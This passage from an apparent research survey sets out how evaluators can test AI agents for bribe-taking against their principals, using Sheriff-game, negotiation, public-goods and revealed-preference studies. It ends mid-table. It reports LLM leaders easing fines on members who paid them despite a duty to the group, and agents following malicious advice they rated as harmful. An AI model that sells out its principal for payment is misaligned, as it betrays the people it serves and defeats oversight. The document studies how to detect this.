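Future offers can also make a small bribe worth taking. If accepting today raises the inspector's expected later bribes by G points, the inspector's reservation bribe falls by G. With G at 1 point, the inspector in the example should accept anything above 1.95. An evaluator can remove this motive by telling the inspector that it will never meet the trader again and that no other trader will learn what it did.

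When an inspector's beliefs are false, the evaluator needs two calculations. The first uses the inspector's stated probability to judge whether the choice was coherent, and the second uses the true frequency of contraband to work out how many points the choice lost. The inspector that overlooks the offer as evidence of contraband and sells passage for 1 point acts sensibly by its own estimate, but loses 1.95 points each time. In Barkan and colleagues' coding contracts, the models' decisions likewise mostly fitted their stated chances of success, but those chances were too high, so the decisions were poor. GPT-4.1 hardly lowered its estimates after repeated failures, and its profit stayed near zero. However, the models stated their chances and their decisions in the same reply, which may have made the two agree more than they otherwise would have.

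An inspector with a false belief needs better information about cargoes. Better arithmetic would not help it.

### Knowing the value and ignoring it

The test assumes that an inspector that can value an offer will use that value when it decides. Robinson, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2026) give reason to doubt this in *Under the Influence*. They gave six models three kinds of task: finding a safe download among dangerous websites, choosing the best of several online listings while avoiding a scam, and choosing which code change to add to a program with a security flaw. GPT-5 acted as an advisor and sent the model suggestions at each step. The advisor's hidden goal was to help in some runs and to steer the model away from the best choice in others.

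Without advice, the agents solved 71% of the tasks. Good advice raised this to 91%, and malicious advice cut it to 31%. In a variant of the experiment, the researchers asked the agents to rate each suggested action from −1 (completely against the task's goal) to 1 (the best possible action). The agents rated malicious suggestions −0.47 on average and helpful ones 0.54. They could tell bad advice from good, yet in the main experiment they often followed the bad advice.

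Robinson and colleagues blame naive trust in the advisor. They built software that separately asks the model which action the advisor wants, how good that action is, and what the model would do without the advice. A formula then chooses between the advised action and the model's own. Under malicious advice, this raised the success rate from 31% to 67%. Much of the recovery may have come from shielding the model from the advice, because a setting that made the software even less willing to follow the advisor did equally well, at 68%. A setting that gave more influence to the model's ratings of the advised actions led to 53% success, still far above 31%. The ratings were therefore good enough to help when the software made the agent use them.

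The experiment was small, with only four web tasks and ten tasks of each other kind. The ratings are averages, so they don't show that an agent rated a particular suggestion as harmful and then followed it. The ability to judge the value of advice also seems to have made some difference, since Gemini 3.6 Flash separated good advice from bad most sharply and lost the least to malicious advice.

This result weakens the case for calling a bribed inspector corrupt on the grounds that it knew better. An inspector that rates a search as worth 3 points but takes a bribe of 1 point to let contraband through may have knowingly sold out its principal, or it may have wrongly trusted the trader. The agents in these tasks often followed harmful advice from an advisor that paid them nothing, although on average they rated such advice as harmful when asked. Accepting the bribe is still an error in the sense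 that it contradicts the inspector's own valuation. Teaching the inspector to calculate expected values would do little good, because it already had the right value and didn't use it.

### Loss-making contracts

Evidence about plain misjudgement comes from bargaining, where agents sometimes accept deals that lose money. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) had language models negotiate as buyer and seller over the quantity of goods and the total payment. Each unit cost the seller 30, and the buyer could resell units at 60 each, but only as many as its customers wanted. The prompts included the payoff formulas and an instruction to reject any offer with a negative expected profit.

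The seller only has to check that the payment covers its costs, but the buyer has to allow for unsold goods. Suppose customers want 40 units on average, with a standard deviation of 10, and the buyer orders 40 to sell at 60 each. Selling them all would bring in 2,400. But demand will sometimes fall below 40, so the buyer can expect to sell only about 36 units, for 2,160. If it agrees to pay 2,300 because it assumes it will sell all 40, it expects a profit of 100 when it should expect a loss of about 140.

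Liang and Xu tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba, divided into three levels. In the main experiment, each model bargained against a copy of itself.

| Level | Models | Negotiations ending in a contract that lost money for one side |
|---|---|---|
| Flagship | GPT-5.2, Gemini-3-Pro, Qwen3-Max | 0.0% |
| Mid-tier | GPT-5-mini, Gemini-3-Flash, Qwen3-32B | 0.6% |
| Baseline | GPT-4o-mini, Gemini-2.5-Flash, Qwen2.5-14B | 19.2% |

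Most of the failures came from GPT-4o-mini, at 36.2%, and Qwen2.5-14B, at 20.0%. These were the only two models that do not reason through a problem before answering. Gemini-2.5-Flash, the baseline model that reasons first, failed in 2.9% of cases. The two models that don't reason first were also the oldest, so the study can't isolate the effect of reasoning. Buyers accepted 109 of the 138 loss-making contracts, as one would expect if the harder calculation caused more mistakes.

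Nobody bribed these agents, and accepting a loss gained them nothing under the payoffs in their prompts. When a weak model accepts a bribe worth less than a search, an evaluator should therefore consider a simple mistake first. Liang and Xu caution that the cause may be wrong arithmetic, a failure to check the result or disregard for the instruction to reject losses. An evaluator can test for wrong arithmetic by asking the model to state the expected profit before it decides. A wrong figure points to arithmetic. If the model gives the correct negative figure and accepts anyway, that points to one of the other two causes.

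A stronger model's decision to take a bribe is harder to excuse as a miscalculation. The flagship models avoided every loss-making contract in the main experiment, so if one of them takes a clearly bad bribe when its prompt gives the odds and payoffs, poor arithmetic is an unlikely explanation. The model may be pursuing a payoff that the evaluator didn't list, or trusting the trader too much. If it disobeys orders to take a bribe that is clearly worth more than a search, its low error rate makes the acceptance harder to dismiss as an accident.

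Neither inference holds when the options are close in value. Across all nine models, 63% of the value the negotiators failed to capture was lost in contracts that were profitable for both sides but had poor terms. Avoiding an obvious loss is easier than finding the best deal, and an inspector must also estimate the odds of contraband for itself. The 3-point bribe in the Sheriff example is worth only 0.05 points more than a search, so even a strong model's decision to take it is poor evidence that the model worked out the value of the search.

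## What language models did when offered bribes in games

The contraband rates in the expected-value example, 85% for merchants who offered a bribe and 29% for the rest, come from the tournament in *SocialGym*. Ten language models played a four-player version of the Sheriff game 135 times. Each game had four rounds, with one player as the sheriff and the other three as merchants, for a total of 1,620 bags. A merchant packed either honest goods or contraband, talked freely with the sheriff and could offer gold. If the sheriff let the bag through, the merchant paid the bribe, up to the amount of gold it had.

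### Searches of bribed and unbribed bags

Bags that came with a bribe were almost three times as likely to hold contraband as bags that didn't, yet the models playing sheriff searched 53% of the bags with a bribe and 55% of the others. These are averages, and the models differed widely.

| Model | Bribed bags it searched | Other bags it searched | Its own bags with contraband | Its average bribe, in gold |
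|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 20% | 36% | 62% | 4.44 |
| GPT-4o | 29% | 69% | 70% | 2.96 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 54% | 47% | 83% | 3.11 |
| Gemma3-27B | 34% | 46% | 92% | 4.45 |
| Gemma3-12B | 37% | 55% | 93% | 4.67 |
| Gemma3-4B | 64% | 40% | 6% | 4.50 |
| Qwen3-32B | 59% | 65% | 98% | 4.81 |
| Qwen3-4B | 53% | 53% | 98% | 5.30 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 82% | 70% | 63% | 3.81 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 84% | 79% | 2% | 3.64 |

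Each model decided on about 160 bags as sheriff, so a gap of less than 15 percentage points could easily be chance. GPT-4o's gap of 40 points is too large for that, and so is Gemma3-4B's gap of 24 points in the opposite direction. The three largest open models and the two strongest OpenAI models were all more lenient with merchants who paid. The four smallest models searched bags with bribes at least as often as bags without bribes.

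GPT-5-mini's leniency is hard to attribute to not knowing what a bribe implies. When it played the merchant, 97% of the bags it offered a bribe for held contraband, and none of its other bags did. Yet as sheriff it let 80% of bribed bags through. It may not have inferred that other merchants' bribes also signalled contraband. The tournament recorded only moves, so there is no stated probability of contraband that would show whether it did.

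### What a search was worth

The sheriffs gained an average of 3.96 gold from a paid bribe and 3.16 from an inspection, but these averages come from different bags, so they don't show that taking the bribe was the better deal. The inspection average includes searches of unbribed bags, most of which held nothing illegal, so it understates what a sheriff would gain by searching a bribed bag. To find the reservation bribe, an evaluator needs the value of searching the bag that the merchant is paying to protect.

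That value depends on the fine for contraband and the compensation for a needless search. *SocialGym* gives both amounts, and the wording of the sheriff's goal, only in its public code. Morrill and colleagues used fines from a different version of the game. The published rates still allow a rough estimate.

Merchants offered bribes for about two-thirds of bags. If the sheriffs had no way to spot smugglers apart from the bribe, about 66% of the bags they searched held contraband. With F for the fine and s for the compensation, the average inspection then gives

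0.66F − 0.34s = 3.16

If the sheriff pays no compensation, the fine F is about 4.8 gold, and searching a bribed bag is worth 0.85 × 4.8 = 4.1 gold. If the compensation is 2 gold, F is about 5.8 gold, and the search is worth 0.85 × 5.8 − 0.15 × 2 = 4.6 gold. Both values are above the average bribe of 3.96 gold. The estimates would be lower if the sheriffs were good at identifying smugglers from what the smugglers said, because a smaller fine would then explain the profits from their searches.

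On this estimate, the average bribe was a slightly bad deal for a sheriff that wanted gold, but the margin was too small to call any single acceptance a mistake. Qwen3-4B's bribes averaged 5.30 gold and were probably large enough to be worth taking, while GPT-4o's averaged 2.96 and probably weren't. The published search rates combine all bribes, so we can't tell from them whether the sheriffs distinguished good offers from bad ones.

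As sheriff, GPT-4o may have been collecting gold wherever it could, taking the money when there was an offer and searching when there wasn't. That could explain why it searched 69% of the bags that were less likely to hold contraband and only 29% of the more suspicious ones. A sheriff gets nothing for passing an unbribed bag. By the same estimate, searching one is worth 0.29F − 0.71s, which is positive as long as the compensation is below about 2.5 gold.

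### Gold, rank and the winning model

A sheriff playing for rank had good reason to search instead of taking such a bribe. The tournament compared each of the four players' final gold with everyone else's. A sheriff that took 4 gold moved ahead of the two merchants who had no part in the deal, but the smuggler who got through gained about 5 gold on the sheriff. A search would have gained the sheriff about as much on those two merchants and also set the smuggler back.

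In Bargaining, another game in the tournament, two players take turns proposing how to split 10 tokens. If a player rejects a split, both get nothing for that round. Whoever has more tokens after ten rounds wins. GPT-5-mini accepted 81% of the offers that gave it less than half. A preference for more points, regardless of what the rival gets, would explain its choices in both games.

GPT-4o accepted 22% of such offers and won 76% of its games, compared with 56% for GPT-5-mini. It gave up tokens to hold a rival back in Bargaining, but in Sheriff it took bribes that helped the smuggler more than itself. These choices may contradict each other, or they may follow from the number of players, since a two-player game has no third player to overtake.

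Qwen3-1.7B, which came first in Sheriff, searched nearly every bag, whether or not it came with a bribe. This strategy works well when two-thirds of all bags hold contraband, and it requires no judgment about individual offers. As a merchant, Qwen3-1.7B offered bribes for 14% of its bags, but none of those bags contained contraband, so these offers are little evidence that it understood what a bribe was worth.

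Qwen3-1.7B's rating also reflects its play as a merchant. It and Gemma3-4B, which came second, were the only models that rarely smuggled, so they may have ranked highest because they traded honestly. Winning also took little skill. Across the four bluffing games, which include Sheriff, the median model was only 32 Elo points above a player that chose legal moves at random, which corresponds to winning about 55% of the time. Elo ratings are based on wins and losses between pairs of players. *Social Gym and SPARTAN* (2026), an earlier draft of the same work, ranked GPT-5-mini first. It tested seven models, not including Qwen3-1.7B or Gemma3-4B, and scored players only by whether they finished in the top half.

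All ten models date from 2024 or 2025, most are small, and the Qwen3 models ran without step-by-step reasoning. In Liang and Xu's negotiations, most of the loss-making deals came from models that didn't reason first, so these results may not generalize well to current inspectors. The sheriffs also had no duty to refuse a bribe, so their choices can show how they valued an offer but not whether they would betray a principal to get it.

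### A leader who can take the money and still punish

Baltaji and Varshney (2026), in *When Transparency Backfires*, gave the inspector such a duty in some of their 4,320 games. They used two newer models, GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5, which both reason before answering, though neither is its developer's strongest.

Five players, all running on the same model, play 15 rounds. Each player receives 10 points per round and decides how many to put into a common pool. The game multiplies the pool and divides it equally, so each contributed point returns 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7 points to every player, depending on the version. A contributor loses 0.3 to 0.7 points on each point it puts in, while the group as a whole gains 0.5 to 2.5. A free rider is a player who contributes nothing but still collects a share.

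One player is the leader for the whole game and acts as the inspector. It sees what everyone contributed and can fine the other members, up to a fixed total per round. The fined points leave the game. In some versions, members can also offer points to the leader or to one another, with a short note attached. The leader accepts or rejects each offer it receives and then sets the fines in a separate step.

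The separate step lets the leader accept a payment and still fine the member who made it, so a leader that goes easy on a paying member does so by choice. In the Sheriff game, taking the bribe and letting the bag through are the same move. Baltaji and Varshney based their game on one that Muthukrishna and colleagues designed for human players in 2017, in which a leader could accept a member's payment or punish that member, but not both.

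All players had instructions to maximize their own earnings, and some leaders had no other instructions. Other leaders were also responsible for maximizing the group's combined earnings. A third set had to put the group's earnings first whenever the two goals conflicted, so only these leaders had a duty that clearly outranked their own payoff.

### Lower fines for members who paid

Leaders running on GPT-5.6 Luna fined free riders much less if the free riders had offered a payment. The following averages come from games where members could not see each other's choices.

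| Leader's instructions | Fine for a free rider who offered nothing | Fine for a free rider who offered a payment | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own earnings | 7.7 | 1.8 | 77% |
| Own and group earnings | 2.1 | 0.4 | 81% |
| Group earnings first | 2.3 | 0.7 | 70% |

Members who contributed something also paid lower fines if they had made an offer.

This leniency could make free riding worthwhile. A member that contributes all 10 points gets back 3 to 7, so it loses 3 to 7 points. Under a leader that had only its own earnings to consider, a free rider that made no offer lost an average of 7.7 points in fines, more than it would have lost by contributing. A free rider whose offer of 1 point was accepted lost about 2.8 points in all, less than it would have lost by contributing in any version of the game. Under the other leaders, free riders already lost little. These comparisons are rough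 because the average fines combine leaders with small and large fining powers.

Part of the gap in fines may have arisen because members made more offers to leaders who were lenient anyway. Members who had offered a payment and escaped a fine offered another in the next round in 75% to 83% of cases.

Baltaji and Varshney also ran games in which one member followed a script, contributing nothing and offering the leader 1 point every round, so even strict leaders faced a free rider who offered them points. When all members could see past choices, leaders who had only their own earnings to consider fined free riders an average of 4.1 points without an offer and 0.3 with one. For leaders who had to put the group first, the averages were much closer, at 1.1 and 0.8. The payment itself therefore probably lowered the fines, but how much depended on the leader's instructions.

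### Whether leniency paid

The leader's payoff in a round, where c is its own contribution, C is the total in the pool and ρ is the return on each contributed point, is

10 − c + ρC + accepted payments

The leader gains a full point for each point it accepts as a bribe, but only 0.3 to 0.7 for each point a member contributes. Fines don't appear in the formula. A leader that wants points should therefore accept every offer unless refusing would improve later rounds. Once it has accepted, going easy on the member can earn it more points only by changing what members do in later rounds.

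Members whose offers the leader refused contributed more in the next round. The increase was 2.9 points under leaders whose only goal was their own earnings, 1.6 under those with both goals and 1.2 under those that put the group first. Multiplying each increase by ρ gives its value to the leader.

| Leader's instructions | ρ = 0.3 | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own earnings | 0.87 | 1.45 | 2.03 |
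| Own and group earnings | 0.48 | 0.80 | 1.12 |
| Group earnings first | 0.36 | 0.60 | 0.84 |

Refusing an offer of 1 point earned the leader more than accepting it in the three cases where the value is above 1. Most members who escaped a fine made the same offer again. If the member would have done so, accepting brought in nearly 2 points over two rounds, and refusing was better only in the top right case. However, the extra contributions might also have continued, and members who were refused may have differed from the others in ways that affected what they did next.

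The leader could also have accepted the payment and fined the member anyway. In the games with a scripted payer, ordinary members who paid a fine after making an offer then raised their contributions by 0.7, 5.5 and 1.7 points under the three kinds of leader, in the table's order. A leader with both goals would have kept the payment and gained another 1.65 to 3.85 points from the next round's pool. Even a purely selfish leader should have considered this option.

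The totals also suggest that leaders lost more from leniency than they gained from payments. When members could make payments, their average contribution under leaders with only their own earnings to consider fell from 7.5 to 6.3 points per round. With four members each contributing 1.2 points less, the leader earned about 1.5 to 3.4 points less per round. Offers were rare, averaging about 0.05 points per member per round under these leaders in the games with a scripted payer. Baltaji and Varshney found a similar level without one. Offers from four members therefore brought in at most about 0.2 points per round. If leniency caused even a fifth of the fall in contributions, it reduced the leader's earnings by more than the payments added.

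Wanting points explains why a leader would take them, but it less easily explains the leniency that followed. The leader may have overestimated the value of future offers, been returning a favor, or been responding to a note that asked for mercy. The last round would be the most informative, since the leader can't expect further offers after it, but the average fines combine all 15 rounds.

### Leaders who had to put the group first

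The group's combined earnings in a round are

50 + (5ρ − 1)C − total fines

Payments don't change the group's total earnings because one player loses what another gains. Fines reduce the total, so a leader serving the group has a reason to keep them low. A fine of 2.3 points is worth imposing only if it raises later contributions by at least 4.6 points when ρ is 0.3, or by about 0.9 when ρ is 0.7. But the same reasoning applies to members who pay the leader and members who don't, so the group's earnings don't justify fining a free rider 2.3 points if it offers nothing and 0.7 if it offers a payment.

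An innocent explanation is that a leader might have treated the payment as a less wasteful penalty, since it takes points from the free rider but, unlike a fine, doesn't destroy any. A free rider who pays 1 point and a fine of 0.7 loses 1.7 points, not far below the 2.3 it would otherwise have lost. If so, the penalty worked poorly, since members who escaped a fine after making an offer kept free riding and paying in 83% of cases under these leaders.

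Of all the behavior in these games, this leniency comes closest to corruption. The leader had a clear duty to the group, received a payment and enforced the rules less strictly against the member who had paid. But the results don't prove that it did so for the points. Enforcement fell by 70% for these leaders, almost as much as the 77% for leaders with no duty to the group. Either the instruction to serve the group did little to weaken the leader's interest in its own earnings, or the leniency came from something else, such as a habit of returning favors, which the instruction might not change either.

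The instruction did limit the damage. Allowing payments reduced the group's earnings by 5.5% under leaders who put the group first and by 8.4% under leaders who had only their own earnings to consider.

### Poor enforcement without bribes

By contrast, Claude Haiku 5.5 members hardly ever offered the leader anything. When a few did, Haiku leaders generally fined them at least as heavily as the other members. Even so, allowing payments reduced group earnings by 11.5% when leaders had only their own earnings to consider. Members contributed 16% less, and the leaders imposed 26% more in fines.

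Baltaji and Varshney attribute this to poor calibration, meaning that the leaders punished too much for what the punishment achieved. They distinguish it from a lack of integrity, where private gain distorts enforcement. Misjudgment and corruption differ in much the same way, and an inspector can fail through either.

In the games where nobody could bribe the leader, Claude Haiku 5.5 misjudged its task and served the group worst when it had to put the group first. Those groups earned 65.6 points per round, and their members contributed 2.1 points on average. When the leader had only its own earnings to consider, groups earned 83.3 points per round and members contributed 6.2. A group in which nobody contributes and nobody pays a fine earns 50.

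### What disclosure changed

In half of the games, all players could see a record of past contributions, offers to the leader, the leader's answers and fines. The notes and any offers between ordinary members stayed private. The table shows how this disclosure affected group earnings in games where members could make payments.

| Model and leader's instructions | Without a scripted payer | With a scripted payer |
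|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna, own earnings | −7.3% | −15.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, own and group earnings | no clear change | −12.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, group earnings first | no clear change | no clear change |
| Claude Haiku 5.5, own earnings | no clear change | −4.5% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5, own and group earnings | no clear change | −6.1% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5, group earnings first | +9.1% | −8.6% |

With GPT-5.6 Luna, disclosure seems to have encouraged members to pay. In games without a scripted payer, offers quadrupled under leaders with only their own earnings to consider and tripled under the others. Members could see from the record that those who paid escaped heavy fines, and they could not replace or punish the leader. Among members who had made an offer and escaped a fine, the share who free rode and paid again rose from 75% to 94% under leaders with only their own earnings to consider,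 but fell from 83% to 63% under leaders who put the group first.

Disclosure also made a single briber more damaging. Adding the scripted payer to a GPT-5.6 Luna group reduced earnings by 15% to 19% without disclosure and by 20% to 26% with it, depending on the leader's instructions. Some loss was inevitable because one member had stopped contributing, but earnings fell by more than that. Under leaders with only their own earnings to consider, the additional loss was 2.3 percentage points without disclosure and 12.1 with it.

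Disclosure also hurt the Claude Haiku 5.5 groups that contained a scripted payer, even though their leaders didn't reward payment, so bribery can't be the whole explanation. Seeing one member contribute nothing may have been enough to discourage the others. The games revealed contributions, offers and fines together, so their results don't separate the effect of seeing a free rider from that of seeing a lenient leader.

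Even with disclosure, GPT-5.6 Luna's leaders treated payers and non-payers differently. In games without a scripted payer, the reduction in fines for free riders who made an offer grew with disclosure from 77% to 90% under leaders who had only their own earnings to consider. It shrank from 70% to 58% under leaders who put the group first. Human officials usually try to hide the bribes they take, but these leaders faced no penalty if others found out, so their openness is weak evidence that they saw nothing wrong in what they did.

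## Revealed-preference tests

To run the expected-value test, an evaluator has to know what the inspector believes about the cargo and which payoffs it might be pursuing. A revealed-preference test requires less of this knowledge. The evaluator keeps the facts about the cargo the same, varies what the inspector can earn, and checks whether any stable payoff could explain all the choices.

Revealed preference means inferring what people value from what they choose when they could have chosen something else. Suppose a shopper buys tea on a day when coffee costs the same. The shopper must like tea at least as much as coffee. The next day the shopper buys coffee, although tea is now cheaper. The shopper could have bought tea and kept the change, so he or she must prefer coffee. No stable ranking explains both purchases, although each makes sense alone.

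### An inspector with ten bags

Suppose ten traders each bring a bag to the checkpoint. The bags are equally suspicious, and each trader offers the same payment to have the bag passed unopened. The inspector decides how many bags to inspect, x, and ends up with y points. In case A, each bag it passes pays 1 point. In case B, each pays only 0.5 points, but the inspector also gets a wage of 3. Its options are:

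- case A: y = 10 − x, or x + y = 10
- case B: y = 3 + 0.5(10 − x), or 0.5x + y = 8

The inspector gives up 1 point of income for each inspection in case A and half a point in case B. Economists represent each trade-off as a budget line.

Say the inspector searches eight bags in case A and two in case B. It has chosen the combinations (8, 2) and (2, 7).

| Combination (inspections, points) | Cost in case A, with a budget of 10 | Cost in case B, with a budget of 8 |
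|---|---|---|
| (8, 2), chosen in case A | 10 | 6 |
| (2, 7), chosen in case B | 9 | 8 |

In case A the inspector chose (8, 2) when it could have had (2, 7) with 1 point to spare. In case B it chose (2, 7) when it could have had (8, 2) with 2 points to spare. These choices contradict each other if the inspector always prefers more points for the same number of inspections. They also look odd without any theory, because the inspector sold only two bags at 1 point each but eight at half a point each.

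### GARP and Afriat's theorem

The Generalized Axiom of Revealed Preference, or GARP, extends this check to any number of cases. Let z_t be the combination the inspector chose in case t, and let p_t·z be the cost of a combination z at the prices of that case. The inspector has revealed a preference for z_t over z_s if it could have afforded z_s when it chose z_t:

p_t·z_s ≤ p_t·z_t

A preference can also run through a chain, for example from z_t to z_r and from z_r to z_s. GARP requires that whenever the inspector has revealed a preference for z_t over z_s, directly or through a chain, z_t cost at least the whole budget in case s:

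p_s·z_t ≥ p_s·z_s

The ten-bag inspector fails the test because it chose (8, 2) over (2, 7) in case A but chose (2, 7) in case B, where (8, 2) would have used only 6 of the 8 available points.

The economist Sydney Afriat proved in 1967 that GARP is exactly the right condition. Krishnamurthy (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization*, sets out his theorem as a list of equivalent statements, which include these three:

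- The choices satisfy GARP.
- There are numbers u_t and λ_t, with every λ_t above zero, such that u_s − u_t ≤ λ_t p_t·(z_s − z_t) for every pair of cases.
- Some utility function that rises with every good explains all the choices.

Here u_t stands for the utility of the choice in case t, and λ_t for the value of a little more budget. For the ten-bag inspector, the inequalities are u_B − u_A ≤ −λ_A and u_A − u_B ≤ −2λ_B. They would put u_B below u_A and u_A below u_B, so no such numbers exist. When the numbers do exist, an evaluator can use them to construct a payoff that fits the choices:

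U(z) = the smallest value, over all cases t, of u_t + λ_t p_t·(z − z_t)

Failing the test is therefore strong evidence, because it rules out every payoff that depends only on inspections and points and keeps rising as points are added, including any the evaluator forgot to list. A payoff that stops rising can still fit. For example, an inspector that wanted 2 points and cared about nothing else would be equally happy with (8, 2) and (2, 7). Passing is weaker evidence, because it shows only that some payoff fits, possibly one the evaluator would never have listed.

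### The efficiency index and the wage

GARP gives only a pass or a fail. Afriat's critical cost efficiency index measures how serious the contradictions are. The evaluator shrinks every budget by a factor e between 0 and 1, and counts a combination as affordable only if it fits within the smaller budget:

p_t·z_s ≤ e × (p_t·z_t)

The index is the highest share e of the budget below which the inspector's choices contain no contradiction. In the example, (2, 7) costs 90% of the budget in case A and (8, 2) costs 75% in case B. The contradiction requires both to be affordable, so it disappears once e drops below 0.9, and the index is 0.9. An inspector with no contradictions scores 1.

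The test hardly works without the wage in case B. Case B would then be 0.5x + y = 5. This line meets the line for case A at (10, 0), where the inspector searches everything and earns nothing, and lies below it everywhere else. The evaluator could catch a contradiction only if the inspector searched all ten bags in case A and sold some in case B. With the wage, the lines cross at (4, 6), so case A pays more if the inspector searches fewer than four bags, and case B pays more if it searches more than four. An inspector contradicts itself if it searches more than four bags in case A and fewer than four in case B.

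The version without a wage also exposes a flaw in the index. Suppose the inspector refuses 1 point per bag in case A, choosing (10, 0), and sells every bag for half a point in case B, choosing (0, 5). This violates GARP, but the index is still 1 because (10, 0) uses exactly the whole budget in case B and exceeds the budget as soon as e falls below 1. Andrews (2026) proves in *Revealed Rationality* that such ties almost never occur if the evaluator draws the prices at random and sets the budgets independently of them.

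### Perfect scores for honest and corrupt inspectors

An inspector that searches every bag chooses (10, 0) in case A and (10, 3) in case B. These choices don't contradict each other, because (10, 3) required 13 points in case A, which was over budget. An inspector that lets every bag through for money chooses (0, 10) in case A and (0, 8) in case B, where (0, 10) was also over budget. Both inspectors satisfy GARP and have an index of 1, so neither result distinguishes them.

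A revealed-preference test can expose incoherence, but it cannot distinguish an honest inspector from a corrupt one. Andrews makes the same point about AI systems in general, which can satisfy every axiom of rational choice while pursuing terrible goals.

Even the inspector that searched every bag may accept a large enough bribe. Suppose its payoff is vx + y, where v is the value of one inspection in points, and therefore its reservation bribe per bag. Any v from 0 to 0.5 fits the inspector that always sells. Any v of 1 or more fits the one that always searches, so it might have sold all ten bags for 2 points each. An evaluator can test for this by offering larger payments, but no finite set of offers can distinguish a very high reservation bribe from a refusal on principle.

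### Power against random choice

Economists measure a test's power with a method Bronars proposed in 1987, by simulating choosers who pick at random from each budget line and counting how many violate GARP. In the ten-bag test, a random chooser picks one of 11 numbers of inspections in each of the two cases, which gives 121 equally likely pairs. Only 34 of these pairs violate GARP, including violations through a tie. Only 28% of random choosers would therefore fail the test, so a pass is weak evidence of coherent preferences.

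More cases make the test stronger. If an evaluator ran ten separate pairs of cases, each with the same 28% chance of catching a random chooser, only about 4% of random choosers would go undetected. *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2023) used 25 budget lines with random prices, and 99.9% of its random choosers violated GARP.

Adding more goods, by contrast, makes GARP easier to satisfy. *The Empirical Content of Revealed Preference in High Dimensions* (Crawford and Tian, 2026) gives an example with two crossing budget lines in which 82% of all possible choices satisfy GARP. With a third good, the share rises to about 95%. The paper proves that the share approaches 100% exponentially fast as the number of goods grows, if the number of choices stays the same and prices keep varying enough between goods. An evaluator should therefore have the inspector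 trade off only money and inspections, without adding goods such as time or reputation.

A test with high power against random choice can still miss an inspector that ignores the payments. An inspector that searches five bags whatever the payments are will pass the test however many cases it includes, because it never gives up one thing for another. Chen and colleagues guarded against this by also checking whether the choosers bought less of a good when its price rose.

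### The acceptance curve

A language model may search five bags on one run and three on the next. Suppose its target is four in both case A and case B, but it often misses by one. Sometimes it will search five in A and three in B, which violates GARP with an index of 0.95 even though its target never changed.

With a single bag, an evaluator can measure this randomness directly from the acceptance curve, the share of runs in which the inspector accepts each offer. The formula for noisy choice from the expected-value test needs one more term to describe the curve:

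share accepting = ε/2 + (1 − ε) / (1 + e^(−(b − b\*)/β))

The threshold b\* is the offer that the inspector accepts half the time. A smaller noise β makes the curve steeper. The error rate ε is the share of runs in which the inspector ignores the offer and accepts or refuses with equal probability. An inspector with an error rate of 10% therefore accepts even worthless offers at least 5% of the time. An evaluator who left out ε might mistake those acceptances for a willingness to take small bribes.

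*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, 2026) separates values from errors in a similar way. Its model of how language models play games about shared resources has one set of parameters for what a player values and another for how it chooses. The second set covers precision, lapses, short-sightedness and a tendency to repeat earlier actions. Estimating both sets together predicted new choices better than assuming perfect planning.

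The S-shape has a basis in how language models produce text. A model gives every candidate for the next word or word fragment a score, and the software picks one at random, favoring those with higher scores. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, prove that this rule is mathematically identical to the standard economic model of noisy choice. A setting called temperature controls the amount of noise. For an inspector that answers in one word, a lower temperature makes the curve steeper without moving the threshold. Their proof doesn't cover a model that reasons at length before answering, since randomness then enters at every step.

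The following made-up curves show what different shapes can suggest.

| Shape | Share accepting offers of 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 points | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Step | 0%, 0%, 0%, 100%, 100% | The inspector has a stable price between 2 and 3 points. |
| Flat line | 33%, 33%, 33%, 33%, 33% | The size of the offer plays no part. |
| Jump at any positive offer | 0%, 95%, 95%, 95%, 95% | The inspector responds to being paid, but not to the amount. |
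| Falling curve | 0%, 80%, 60%, 30%, 10% | The inspector takes large offers as a sign of guilt. |

An evaluator can compare the position of a step with the reservation bribes under different payoffs. In the Sheriff example, a step near 2.95 points would fit an inspector that wants points, and one near 4.65 would fit an inspector that also counts the principal's losses. But a sharp step doesn't prove careful calculation. In *Information Limits and Attractor Dynamics in Economies of Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), a study of simulated markets, changes in incentives either switched a whole population of agents to a different pattern of behavior or had no effect. A single inspector might behave similarly. A gentle slope can also mislead. If an inspector has a step at 1 point under one wording and at 3 points under another, pooling the runs would make the curve look gradual.

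If the inspector's pass rate stays near zero whatever the payment, the inspector either refuses every offer or has a price above the highest one. If the rate stays near 100% even when nothing is offered, the inspector passes everyone and the payments make no difference. A constant rate in between may reflect arbitrary choices, but it may also reflect a good strategy, since the best inspector in the basic inspection game passes a third of all cargoes at random.

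Accepting any positive offer makes sense if refusing earns nothing. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split a sum of money, and if the other refuses, neither gets anything. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models*, found that GPT-4o was willing to accept 1 dollar in all 100 runs. An inspector that could earn 3 points from a search would lower its own payoff by accepting a smaller offer. Accepting every offer might also mean that the inspector treats any offer as a request it should grant.

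An acceptance rate that falls as offers grow is coherent if traders who offer more are more likely to be carrying contraband. If the prompt fixes the probability of contraband and the rate still falls, no payoff that rises with money can explain it. The inspector may have learned to refuse blatant bribes and treat small ones as courtesies.

Small dips in any of these curves mean little. If the true acceptance rate is 50%, the measured rate has a standard error of 11 percentage points with 20 runs per offer, and 5 points even with 100 runs.

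### How consistent language models are

Chen and colleagues ran the first GARP tests on a language model, GPT-3.5-Turbo. In each of 25 tasks, the model divided 100 points between two goods with different prices. The goods were two risky assets, payments now and in a month, payments to itself and to another person, or meat and tomatoes. Over 100 repetitions of each set of tasks, the average efficiency index was at least 0.997 for every pair of goods. People who did the same tasks in the same format averaged between 0.963 and 0.985.

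Wang and colleagues repeated the risk and sharing tasks with four later models. The table gives each model's average index for the two tasks, risk first. The sharing task is the closest to an inspector's choice between its own payoff and someone else's.

| Model | Standard format | Choosing from listed options | All 25 tasks in one prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
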